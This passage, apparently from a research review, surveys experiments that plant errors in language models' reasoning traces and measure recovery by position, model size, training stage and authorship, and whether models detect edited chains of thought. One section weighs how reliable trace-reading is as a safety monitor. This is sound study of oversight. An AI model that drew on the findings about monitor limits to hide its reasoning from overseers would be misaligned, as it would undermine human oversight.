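| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 86.5% / 3.9% | 74.8% / 22.3% | 57.9% / 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.3% / 12.4% | 40.8% / 62.8% | 40.1% / 65.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 38.5% / 5.1% | 52.4% / 2.7% | 20.2% / 16.8% |

Llama was less accurate than Gemma on every set and followed planted errors more often. MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard were about equally difficult for Llama, and its propagation rates on them were nearly equal too. This supports Jia and Mu's view that propagation depends on how difficult a task is for the particular model.

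After a text error on GSM8K (a sentence asserting a wrong final answer), Llama wrote nothing further in 97.7% of cases. Jia and Mu count these replies as propagation but exclude them from their main results, because stopping after a stated answer does not show that the model reasoned from it.

The reasoning model rarely followed a planted error. Jia and Mu attribute this to a habit of checking its work that it learned in training, but the placement of the error could also explain it. They altered the write-up after the thinking had ended, so if the thinking remained in the context, the model could have taken the right answer from there. Wrong answers became more common as its accuracy fell, but the increase was less steep than for the other two models. The sample was much smaller, at 1,603 continuations, and included only write-ups of at least four steps.

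### Early errors against late ones

An early error can affect everything that follows, but it also gives the model more time to notice the mistake. Studies differ on which effect is stronger. In Jia and Mu's experiment on Gemma, errors injected a quarter of the way through the trace led to wrong answers 33.5% of the time. The rate was 27.4% for errors injected halfway through and 22.5% for those injected at three quarters.

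Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found the opposite on GSM8K in *ASCoT*. They changed a number or an operator in one step of each correct trace and had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct resume from there.

| Steps in trace | Altered step | Error | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | Number | 95.75% | 81.11% | 14.64 |
| 4 | 3 | Number | 95.75% | 66.19% | 29.56 |
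| 4 | 4 | Number | 95.75% | 44.06% | 51.69 |
| 3 | 2 | Operator | 96.19% | 78.28% | 17.91 |
| 3 | 3 | Operator | 96.19% | 39.41% | 56.78 |
| 2 | 2 | Operator | 98.85% | 54.88% | 43.97 |

They call this pattern "late-stage fragility" and suggest that a model becomes committed to its reasoning as it proceeds. But an appendix to the same paper reports drops of 59.92, 60.47 and 61.70 for numerical errors at steps 2, 3 and 4. If those figures describe the same experiment, position hardly matters for numerical errors.

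Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* that the first step matters most in reasoning models. They start a new step wherever the model writes "Alternatively", so a single step can run to thousands of tokens. In one analysis without planted errors, they stopped R1-Distill-Qwen-7B after its first step and asked for an answer. When that answer was wrong, the model's full trace reached the right answer 40 percentage points less often than when it was right. Harder questions could explain some of this correlation, although the gap also appeared within broad bands of difficulty.

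They then planted an error in the model's own write-up of a correct solution by removing the lines that announced the answer and changing the remaining result by 1 or 10. In their example, the last line adds 100 and 13 and gets 103 instead of 113. They placed this text at the start of the model's thinking, followed by "Alternatively". R1-Distill-Qwen-7B reached the right answer 94.8% of the time after the unaltered solution and 28.5% after the altered one. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell from 71.4% to 37.0%.

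A third test, LaBoR, gave models first steps that R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had itself written for 53 competition problems. Most of the eight open models tested scored 3.7 to 11.4 points lower than when they received only the question, a difference of about two to six answers. Qwen3-235B-A22B, which had the highest accuracy (47.2%), was unaffected.

The selection of these first steps makes the drops hard to interpret. Liao and colleagues counted a step as flawed if R1-Distill-Qwen-7B could not give the right answer immediately after it, though a correct but incomplete step would also fail this test. They also kept only steps after which both that model and its 14-billion-parameter version had failed, which favours hard problems and steps that are hard to recover from. They did not plant the same errors at later positions, so their tests cannot show that an early error does more harm than a late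 one.

### What could explain the disagreement

An altered final result explains the largest drops in both papers. The last step of a short GSM8K trace usually calculates the answer. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a baker has 90 cookies and bakes 30 more, and the altered last step gives a total of 115 instead of 120, so the model only has to state the answer. The altered solution that Liao and colleagues placed at the beginning also contains a complete calculation with a wrong result. Although Zhang and colleagues call their error late and Liao and colleagues call theirs early, both errors change the result of an otherwise finished solution. Jia and Mu's latest errors came three quarters of the way through, usually before the last step, which may be why they found no comparable effect.

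A corrupted conclusion may also affect how people and models judge a trace. *Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent* found that errors near the end of medical reasoning lowered its judged quality more than errors near the beginning, but it did not measure whether a model recovered.

Later errors may do more damage partly because **fewer steps are left for repair**. In Zhang and colleagues' four-step problems, a wrong number lowered scores by 14.64 points with two steps left and by 29.56 with one. An altered operator at step 2 lowered scores by 17.91 points when another step followed and by 43.97 when it was the last step, although in the latter case the final result was also altered. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026), a study of models working through scientific tasks over many turns, found that three kinds of disturbance did more damage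 when they came later. The average loss from one rose from 3.4% to 9.6%. The study suggests that late disturbances leave less opportunity for checking and correction.

Jia and Mu's results do not fit this explanation. Wrong answers were more common when more steps remained, rising from 19.7% with one or two steps left to 41.0% with nine or more. Further steps give a model more chances to repair an error but also to build on it, and longer traces may come from harder questions. When Jia and Mu compared only traces with three or four steps left, the wrong-answer rates were 29.4% for early errors, 23.1% for middle ones and 30.6% for late ones. Even this comparison mixes tasks, because many of the failures after late errors came from BIG-Bench Hard.

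In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied failures that occurred naturally. They cut Qwen3-4B's failed traces on competition problems at ten evenly spaced points and sampled 16 continuations from each point. In the traces they plotted, continuations from early cuts often succeeded, but the success rate fell sharply at later cuts and stayed low. A later cut both keeps more of the faulty reasoning and leaves fewer tokens under a fixed limit, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

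Reasoning training does not fully explain why some studies find early errors more harmful and others late ones. Zhang and colleagues found late errors more harmful in a model without reasoning training, but Jia and Mu's main model, which also had no reasoning training, did worse after early errors. Among reasoning models, Li and Goyal's distractions did the most damage at the very start, while most of the models von Recum and colleagues tested easily recovered from a wrong step 10% of the way through. Errors at the very beginning may therefore affect models differently from other early errors.

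The kind of task may matter more. Only about a tenth of Jia and Mu's 21,238 continuations came from GSM8K, so their result on position mostly describes text errors in MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. In a multiple-choice question, a model that has already written several correct arguments has evidence against a false claim that comes later. In a word problem, a later number often combines several earlier results, so the model has more work to redo when that number is replaced than after an early error. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

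The length and layout of a trace also complicate comparisons. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupted individual steps in bracket-matching, logic and GSM8K problems. Text after the first 70% to 85% of the trace had little or negative effect on the answer, possibly because the model had already reached its answer and was only restating or checking it. But in a four-step trace where the decisive calculation comes last, the answer depends on the final quarter.

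*Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) also found early disturbances harder to recover from, but it simulated hardware faults during generation instead of planting false text. All the faults fell within the first 64 tokens, so its comparison of early and late faults does not cover the end of a long trace.

A direct test of how an error's position affects recovery would insert the same kind of error at several positions, leave the final result out of the altered text, and give the model the same amount of space to continue after each error. It would also need a harmless edit at each position as a control, since early and late edits may disrupt a model to different degrees.

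### Reading traces as a safety check

Some researchers propose monitoring models by reading their traces for mistakes or signs of misconduct. Jia and Mu argue that their results create a problem for this approach on both easy and hard tasks. On easy tasks, the trace often does not determine the answer, so an error in it can cause a false alarm and a clean trace can hide a shortcut. On hard tasks, the model follows its trace, but a monitor has to catch a wrong step before the model commits to it. They conclude that hard tasks need monitoring most but also leave the least time to intervene.

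A model that recovers silently may still use its trace, following the correct steps and rejecting the wrong ones. The argument about easy tasks overlooks this possibility because it treats silent recovery as a sign that the trace went unused. Gemma's 94.5% silent recovery rate on GSM8K therefore shows only that single errors rarely determined its answers.

On hard tasks, how quickly a monitor must catch an error depends on how people use it. A monitor that steers the model while it is still writing must act quickly. But a monitor can also read the finished trace before anyone acts on the answer. Propagation then helps the monitor, because the wrong step that led to the wrong answer is still in the text. Jia and Mu write in their abstract that errors spread before any monitor can intervene, but they allow in their discussion that a monitor could in principle catch them.

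Jia and Mu also used small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and wrote the mistakes themselves. How a model responds to a wrong number or a false fact may be a poor guide to whether its trace would reveal a plan it had formed itself. They measured only how the text affects the answer, but monitoring also depends on whether the text reflects the computation that produced it.

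## Recovery compared across model sizes, generations and training stages

Jia and Mu's models were too similar in size to show whether larger models recover better. Aravindan and Kejriwal compared 13 models, from Ministral 3B, with 3 billion parameters, to DeepSeek v3.2, with 685 billion. Five were closed models whose developers do not publish a size. Each model completed partial GSM8K solutions in their original form and in an altered one, with 100 problems for each of five alterations:

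- **Arithmetic error:** a program changes the result of one equation.
- **Unit change:** Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrites an amount in another unit, such as seconds instead of minutes.
- **False assertion:** a program adds a sentence saying that the problem's author believes a wrong equation.
- **Skipped steps:** a program removes steps and ends the text with "Therefore, the answer is:".
- **Extra steps:** Claude Sonnet 4.5 adds irrelevant remarks.

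The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost. A negative number is a gain.

| Model | Parameters | Arithmetic error | Unit change | False assertion | Skipped steps | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 3B | 58 | 33 | 7 | 15 | 6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4B | 56 | 11 | 7 | 0 | −2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8B | 35 | 7 | 17 | 3 | 0 |
| Ministral 8B | 8B | 29 | 6 | 2 | 10 | −3 |
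| Llama 4 Scout | 109B | 5 | 5 | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 235B | 3 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral Large | 675B | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 685B | 6 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | unpublished | 25 | 20 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | unpublished | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | unpublished | −1 | 3 | 4 | 0 | −1 |
| GPT-5.2 | unpublished | 7 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | unpublished | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
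| **Average** | | **18.0** | **8.6** | **2.8** | **2.2** | **0.4** |

Arithmetic errors lowered the scores of the four smallest models by 29 to 58 points, and those of the four open models above 100 billion parameters by only 3 to 8. Among the latter, models with more parameters did no better. The improvement must come somewhere between 8 and 109 billion parameters, but the study has no model of known size in that range.

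Aravindan and Kejriwal fitted a line to these results and found that the loss shrinks by 17 points for every tenfold increase in model size. They had to guess the sizes of the closed models, using 1 trillion parameters for GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, and 1.5 trillion for the other two. The guess for GPT-4o-mini is hard to believe, since OpenAI sold it as a small model. A line through only the eight models with published sizes is steeper, at about 21 points per tenfold increase, so the trend does not depend on the guesses.

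The near-complete recovery of the large models is closer to a best case than a typical one. The problems were easy, with solutions of 3 to 10 steps, and some errors were obvious, such as 40 − 7 = 89. The partial solution also seems to have been in the user's message, where Tsui's models corrected errors more readily. The gap between small and large models is far too big to be due to chance, but chance may well explain the order among the large models. The published significance marks don't help, because Llama 3.1 8B's 35-point loss has none, while a 6-point loss in another test is marked as significant at the 99% level.

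The small losses from false assertions and extra steps may partly reflect copying rather than good judgement. In all three printed examples of extra steps, and in two of the four examples of false assertions, the partial solution already contains the correct final result, so the model only has to copy it, much as in a finished-chain test. In one case, Ministral 3B copied the wrong line, answering 4 after reading that Roger has 14 − 12 = 2 more pieces of candy and then that the problem's author thinks 14 − 12 = 4.

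### Why a changed unit is a different kind of error

Changing the unit in a step, unlike introducing an arithmetic error, can leave the step true. In one problem, David takes 10 minutes to wash 4 windows and has 64 to wash. The altered solution ends with 10 × 16 minutes = 9,600 seconds, which is correct. GPT-4o-mini recalculated the expected answer, 160 minutes, but then converted it to seconds and answered 9,600. This was marked wrong because the question asked for minutes, even though the amount of time was right.

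To prevent this failure, the model has to compare the unit with the one in the question, because rechecking the arithmetic cannot catch it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this in a homework problem and replaced 10,800 seconds with 180 minutes. It also called the 10,800 seconds incorrect, although the two amounts are equal.

Aravindan and Kejriwal warn that many questions, such as "How long will it take?", don't specify a unit, so a correct answer in seconds can count as wrong. This could inflate the measured losses for models of every size, and may be one reason the loss from unit changes depends less on size, shrinking by only about 4 points for each tenfold increase in model size.

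Only Ministral 3B and GPT-4o-mini lost 20 points or more from unit changes. The four open models above 100 billion parameters lost 1 to 7, about as much as from arithmetic errors. These results contradict the paper's conclusion that even the largest models lose 20 to 30 points from unit changes. That conclusion seems to depend on counting GPT-4o-mini as a trillion-parameter model.

### Recovery during pre-training

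Finished models of different sizes also differ in their data and training. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*, Essential AI (2025) avoided some of these differences by following one family of models, OLMo-2, through pre-training. In this first stage of training, a model learns to predict ordinary text, before developers train it to follow instructions or reason at length. OLMo-2's developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Essential AI tested 40 checkpoints of the versions with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters.

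The researchers started from correct solutions, taken from the dataset or from a stronger model. For five of the six tasks, GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3 then added small errors that led to a wrong answer. For TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the researchers used a text-similarity model instead. They checked that no reasoning chain revealed its misleading purpose, added "Wait," to the end and had each checkpoint continue the reasoning.

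They measured training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 198 billion tokens used about 8 × 10²¹ operations, and a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 4.8 trillion tokens used about 110 times as many. The table shows how closely three measures rose with the logarithm of compute, where a correlation of 1 means a perfect straight line and 0 means no linear relation.

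| Task | Corrupted chains | All correct answers | Correct, error acknowledged | Correct, error not acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6,511 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| CRUXEval, finding a program's input | 605 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| CRUXEval, finding a program's output | 704 | 0.72 | 0.71 | −0.16 |
| GSM8K | 9,070 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.01 |
| GSM8K-Platinum, a cleaned version | 8,223 | 0.84 | 0.86 | −0.01 |
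| TriviaQA | 2,961 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

The researchers used DeepSeek-V3 to classify a reply as explicit reflection if it acknowledged and addressed an error, whether or not its answer was right. They called every other correct reply "implicit reflection", which corresponds to silent recovery but also includes lucky guesses and answers recalled from training. On three tasks, human labelers agreed with 95% to 100% of DeepSeek-V3's explicit labels, but it missed 24% to 39% of the replies they considered explicit, so the last column includes some explicit repairs.

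On the mathematics tasks, nearly all the improvement came from replies that acknowledged an error. One early checkpoint, trained on 198 billion tokens, wrote "Wait, we forgot the cow!" and gave a new answer. On TriviaQA, correct answers that did not acknowledge an error also became more common, as one would expect when a model simply learns more facts.

Rising accuracy doesn't by itself show that the models became better at correcting errors, because a checkpoint that is better at mathematics will solve more problems whatever precedes its answer. The rate of explicit reflection, which includes replies with wrong answers, is better evidence of a change in behaviour. It also rose with compute on every task, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.85. Essential AI's most prominent figure, recovery in 231 of 240 combinations of checkpoint and task, is much weaker evidence, because a single correct answer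 among hundreds or thousands was enough for a combination to count.

#### The effect of "Wait,"

On GSM8K-Platinum, the researchers compared the usual ending with no added word and with "Wait, I made a mistake". Accuracy rose with training even when they added nothing. With "Wait,", it closely followed a weighted average of the other two conditions:

accuracy with "Wait," = *e* × *A*(mistake) + (1 − *e*) × *S*(nothing)

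Here *e* is the share of replies to "Wait," that acknowledge an error, *A*(mistake) is the accuracy after "Wait, I made a mistake", and *S*(nothing) is the rate of silent recovery when nothing is added. If a checkpoint had an *e* of 40%, an *A*(mistake) of 50% and an *S*(nothing) of 10%, its accuracy would be 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 26%.

When "Wait," led a model to acknowledge an error, the model did about as well as when it was told there was one. Essential AI takes this as proof that acknowledging the error causes the higher accuracy. The experiment shows that adding "Wait," helps, but it is less conclusive about the acknowledgement, because the model may acknowledge errors mainly on problems where it can already find the right answer.

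#### The models' own mistakes

Essential AI also gave the checkpoints their own wrong answers, followed by "Wait,". It used only questions that every checkpoint of the same size had failed, which left as few as 41 per task. In 154 of the 240 combinations (about 64%), the checkpoint corrected at least one answer. The paper incorrectly describes this as success in about 64% of attempts.

With more training, the models acknowledged their own errors more often on every task (correlations of 0.49 to 0.88). Their accuracy rose less consistently, with correlations of 0.09 to 0.44 on five of the six tasks. This is unsurprising given how the questions were selected, since a model can flag an answer as possibly wrong long before it can solve the problem.

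#### What this means for reinforcement learning

In its R1 report, DeepSeek described reflection as emerging from a model's interaction with its reinforcement learning environment. Essential AI's checkpoints could correct planted errors without such training, so reinforcement learning cannot be the only source of the ability. It may still lead models to correct errors regularly rather than occasionally.

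Two later papers fit this division of labour. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning did not produce self-correction in Korean in models that reasoned too poorly in Korean beforehand. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) argues that models learn when to reconsider an answer from reinforcement learning, but not from imitating example traces.

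### Finding the error and recovering from it

Von Recum and colleagues also ran BIG-Bench Mistake, a benchmark in which a model reads a reasoning trace and must find the first wrong step. The table shows the percentage of correct locations for some of the models. GPT-4 received worked examples in its prompt, while the reasoning models received none.

| Model | Multistep arithmetic | Tracking shuffled objects | Logical deduction | Closing brackets | Word sorting |
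|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 44.0 | 62.3 | 40.7 | 17.1 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 76.0 | 82.9 | 57.2 | 15.2 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 76.4 | 83.8 | 76.8 | 38.1 | 50.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 55.3 | 51.6 | 7.3 | 9.4 | 11.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 88.2 | 72.8 | 17.5 | 19.6 | 16.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 86.8 | 87.8 | 30.1 | 39.7 | 25.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 89.4 | 86.3 | 31.4 | 42.4 | 30.7 |
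| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 78.3 | 86.8 | 25.0 | 35.8 | 29.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 90.3 | 94.6 | 66.9 | 66.7 | 53.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 90.7 | 92.0 | 78.3 | 73.5 | 50.7 |
| o3 | 91.0 | 92.0 | 82.7 | 88.7 | 64.3 |

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and the open reasoning models QwQ-32B and gpt-oss-120b found far more errors than GPT-4 on every task. None of the R1-Distill models matched GPT-4 in logical deduction or word sorting, so von Recum and colleagues' claim that reasoning models outperform even larger models without reasoning training does not hold for all reasoning models.

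A model can recover from an error that it would fail to locate. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B found the first error in 42% of the bracket traces and 31% of the logical deduction traces. In von Recum and colleagues' continuation test, which included both kinds of task, the same model reached the right answer 98.9% of the time after one wrong step. That test was easier in one respect, because the model had already solved all the problems. It also didn't require the model to locate the error. A model that distrusts a half-sorted list of words can sort them again from the beginning without working out which step went wrong.

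Knowing where an error is doesn't guarantee recovery, because the model must also be able to do that step correctly. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Phi-4 solved fewer than 40% of the problems even when the location of the error was known.

Finding a false step is also different from recognizing that someone has edited the trace. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* that recent reasoning models had only modest success at recognizing edits and did about as well with other models' traces as with their own.

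### Size, reasoning training and release date

The four R1-Distill-Qwen models give the cleanest comparison of sizes because DeepSeek trained all of them on R1's traces. The ability to locate errors and recover from them improved greatly between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters and much less between 14 and 32 billion. However, larger models were worse than smaller ones at abandoning a short irrelevant thought planted in their reasoning.

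The two Qwen3-30B models offer the best comparison for reasoning training because they share a size and generation. The Thinking version, trained to reason at length, scored 20 to 48 points higher on brackets, logical deduction and word sorting, but less than 1 point higher on arithmetic and shuffled objects. These scores measure how well the models locate errors, not how often they recover from them. Jia and Mu's reasoning model recovered far more often than their other two models, but the placement of the error could also explain that difference.

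Release date is the hardest factor to isolate. GPT-5.2 lost 7 points from arithmetic errors and GPT-4o-mini, released about a year and a half earlier, lost 25, but the newer model is probably also much larger. Llama 3.1 8B, from July 2024, and the December 2025 version of Ministral 8B are about the same size. After an arithmetic error, they solved 61 and 69 of 100 problems respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance. There is a stronger hint of progress between generations on BIG-Bench Mistake, where Qwen3-30B Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, beat the older GPT-4 on three of the five tasks.

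Newer models do not always repair more failures. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Flash repaired about twice as large a share of failed program states as its successor, V4.1 Flash. V4.1 Flash broke less of what already worked, and the two finished with the same completion rate. Each model was repairing its own failures rather than injected ones, so the two had different sets to repair.

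### Why the strongest models are the least tested

A continuation test requires control over the model's thinking, which developers of closed models rarely give. OpenAI shows users only summaries of o3's and o4-mini's reasoning, according to its *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that the full trace is available for gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download, but not for the models OpenAI hosts.

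Anthropic allowed prefilling for the Claude 4 generation only with extended thinking turned off, so researchers couldn't use it to alter the extended thinking. Some of its models now return an error for any prefilled text, according to Anthropic's developer documentation. Programmers receive Claude's reasoning in encrypted blocks and send them back as the conversation continues. They can't read the reasoning in these blocks, so they can't edit it to change a number, for example. For some accounts, Anthropic also rejects a request if the messages before such a block have changed.

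Outside researchers can put a corrupted trace in a closed model's prompt, as Cui and colleagues did with o1 and o3-mini, but this tests how the model treats text it is given rather than errors in its own reasoning. The large continuation studies have therefore used open models, mostly with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The developers of closed models could run the same tests internally.

The closest evidence for models from the second half of 2026 comes from agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. *SecondChance* (2026) distinguishes correcting an error from completing the recovery. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, completed 16% of recoveries unaided and 27% with a repair plan. In one of the three test environments, Llama-3.3-70B corrected 26% of the errors with a plan but completed no recoveries there. Among the open models, size did not reliably predict recovery. With a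 plan, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-35B completed more recoveries in every environment than the larger Llama-3.3-70B, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B.

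## Whether models notice the errors they fail to repair

A model that builds on the false sum 42 + 14 = 54 can usually add 42 and 14 correctly when asked. It may have written the next line without checking the sum, or its activations may have encoded that the sum was wrong without affecting the text. A model that accepts a false claim about econometrics may lack the knowledge to reject it. All three count as the same failure in a recovery rate, though more knowledge would help only in the last case. Researchers have tried to tell them apart by moving the same error into someone else's message, asking models whether anyone has edited their text, and measuring activations.

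### The same error in the user's message and the model's reply

Tsui's benchmark places each error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, and changes nothing else. A model that corrects the error in the user's message evidently has the knowledge to correct it, so a failure in its own reply needs another explanation. Tsui measures the gap as follows, where *A* is the share of problems on which the model reaches the right answer despite the error:

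blind spot = 1 − *A*(own reply) / *A*(user's message)

Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer on 97.4% of corrupted GSM8K problems when the error was in the user's message and on 65.5% when it was in the model's own reply. This gives a blind spot of 1 − 0.655 / 0.974 = 0.328, where 0 means that it makes no difference where the error is placed and 1 means that the model never recovers from an error in its own reply.

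The benchmark has three parts. SCLI5 has 286 trivial questions with wrong answers, such as the claim that C comes after A. GSM8K-SC has 1,313 word problems with planted reasoning errors. PRM800K-SC has 448 harder problems with real mistakes made by language models. The table shows how often the models reached the right answer.

| Where the error stood | SCLI5 | GSM8K-SC | PRM800K-SC |
|---|---|---|---|
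| **14 open models without reasoning training (average)** | | | |
| Own reply | 50% | 18% | 20% |
| Own reply, followed by "Wait" | 96% | 80% | 50% |
| User's message | 91% | 88% | 62% |
| **Claude 3.5 Haiku** | | | |
| Own reply | 69% | 33% | 8% |
| User's message | 82% | 88% | 38% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | | | |
| Own reply | 43% | 66% | 58% |
| User's message | 100% | 97% | 88% |

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across the 14 open models, 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Because the blind spot is a ratio, it can be larger even when the gap in accuracy is smaller. Haiku's largest blind spot was 79%, on PRM800K-SC, where its accuracy differed by 30 points between the two placements. Sonnet 4's largest was 57%, on SCLI5, where its accuracy differed by 57 points.

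Surprisingly, Sonnet 4 did worst on the simplest questions, probably because a planted reply such as "The answer is 3" is already complete and the natural next step is to end the turn. When the error is in the user's message, the model always has to reply. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of who appears to have written the error from the effect of where it occurs in the conversation. The blind spot is therefore weak evidence that models trust their own work more than other people's.

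Appending "Wait" to the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, from 64.5% to about 7%. This is good evidence that the models often had the knowledge they failed to use, because the word doesn't indicate where the error is or what the right value would be. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. Qwen3-14B allows an especially clean comparison because it can run with or without long thinking on the same weights. With an error in its own reply, it averaged 12% across the three sets without thinking, 87% without thinking but with "Wait", and 84% with thinking.

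However, every problem in the benchmark contains an error, so a model gains from any prompt that makes it reconsider. The results cannot show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

The gap also appears outside mathematics. In a task that requires tracking objects as people swap them, Qwen3-14B recovered from 99.6% of errors in the user's message but only 9.6% of errors in its own reply. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct recovered from only 25% of errors in the user's message, so a lack of ability explains most of its failures. Most of the reasoning models that Tsui tested had small blind spots, and some did slightly better with errors in their own replies.

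### Errors that the model made itself

Tsui showed each of three small models its own wrong solutions as if a user had supplied them, to see how many of its errors the model could have corrected. The solutions came from two existing collections.

| Model | Kind of error | Number | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Mathematics (ProcessBench) | 198 | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Mathematics (ProcessBench) | 172 | 6.4% |
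| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Mathematics (ProcessBench) | 274 | 9.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Factual (RewardBench 2) | 76 | 5.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Factual (RewardBench 2) | 130 | 10.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Mathematics (RewardBench 2) | 138 | 4.3% |

Tsui concludes that the models had the knowledge to correct at least 4.3% to 10.8% of the errors they failed to correct. Even this lower bound may be slightly too high, because a model that solves the problem again will sometimes get it right without having noticed the original error.

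Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached the right answer on 65% of the GSM8K-SC problems when the planted error was in the user's message, but on only 9.9% of the ProcessBench problems, where the errors were its own. The ProcessBench problems are harder on the whole, but excluding the two hardest sources raises the second figure only to 12.4%.

Artificial wording probably explains little of this contrast. The mistakes in PRM800K-SC came from real model output, yet the 14 open models corrected 62% of them on average when they appeared to come from a user. However, other models had made those mistakes, and several of the 14 are much larger than the three in the table. A model's own uncorrected errors differ in that they occur on problems the model has already failed, whereas the usual injection experiment keeps only problems the model has solved.

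Planted errors are therefore a reasonable stand-in for slips, which are mistakes on steps the model can do correctly, but a poor one for errors that come from ignorance or a wrong approach. Slips like the planted ones may be a minority of natural failures, as they were in the GPT-4 traces that Yee and colleagues checked. A high recovery rate after planted errors does not imply the same rate after natural ones.

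Tsui's check also cannot show how often models naturally correct their own errors, because its sample contains only errors that survived to the end of a solution. A model could correct most of its errors as it writes and still correct only a tenth of those that remain.

### Whether models can tell that someone has edited their text

A model might respond to a planted error because it recognizes that the text is not its own, whether or not it notices anything false. Napa and colleagues tested this kind of recognition in four open reasoning models: gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B-Thinking. They changed half of the traces, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. In the prompt, they warned the models that someone might have modified their reasoning.

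In one version of the test, the models judged a finished trace. In another, they received the first half of a trace and had to flag any changes as they continued it. The edits included paraphrasing the trace, replacing it with another model's trace for the same problem, deleting its second half, and adding an irrelevant sentence about the Amazon rainforest. Accuracy was usually only modestly above 50%, and many results did not differ significantly from chance. On GPQA science questions and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, most models did not reliably notice that half their reasoning was missing. In early trials without a warning, they did no better than chance.

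The researchers also told the models that a single step had changed and how, then asked them to locate it. On MMLU-Pro, the models found an added sentence about rainforests in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases, but found deleted or paraphrased steps in only a few percent. In one success, Kimi noticed that a trace discussed options A to G and then jumped to I. When the added sentence was related to the problem but did not follow from the previous step, the detection rate while continuing the trace fell below 50%.

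None of these edits deliberately made a step false. A paraphrase can be sound reasoning, and a correct trace from another model contains little to flag. Poor detection of such edits therefore does not show that a model would miss an error such as 42 + 14 = 54. It does suggest that reasoning models rarely treat a planted step as suspicious merely because someone else wrote it, so their recoveries in injection experiments more likely depend on the step's content.

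#### Edits that contradict a model's preferences

Some closed models do better, at least with a different kind of edit. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between pairs such as indie games and blockbuster games. They kept only questions that a model answered the same way across seven wordings, then planted text arguing for the other option in the model's reasoning, the start of its answer, or an earlier turn of the conversation. After the model had finished, they asked it whether it had written all of the text.

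Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of the planted passages, depending on where they were, and never mistook its own text for planted text. With the most helpful prompt, it identified 95% of the passages planted in its reasoning. The researchers could not edit the hidden reasoning of closed models, so for these models they used a block of visible text labelled as thinking instead.

The kind of edit explains part of the difference between the two studies. A passage in favour of blockbusters contradicts an answer that the model gives every time, whereas most of Napa and colleagues' edits contradict nothing. The choice of models also matters, because Napa and colleagues tested only open models, and the open models in Wang and colleagues' experiment (Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3) almost never identified planted text either.

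Wang and colleagues also recorded whether the model returned to its usual preference. Recognizing the planted text and resisting it often came apart in Opus 4.5:

| Where the text was | Identified it but followed it | Resisted it without identifying it |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| Earlier turn | 4% | 28% |

The middle column comes closest in these experiments to showing a model that notices a problem and fails to repair it. But the model was asked about authorship after it had answered, so it may have recognized the text only when it looked back. The last column resembles silent recovery.

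Identifying the planted passage and resisting it also depended on different features of the text. When another model reworded the passage, the three Claude models' odds of identifying it were 4.7 to 22.7 times as high, but the rewording had little effect on whether they followed it. Resistance depended instead on whether the passage argued against the model's usual preference, which multiplied the odds of resistance by 6.5 to 32.4 in the eight models tested.

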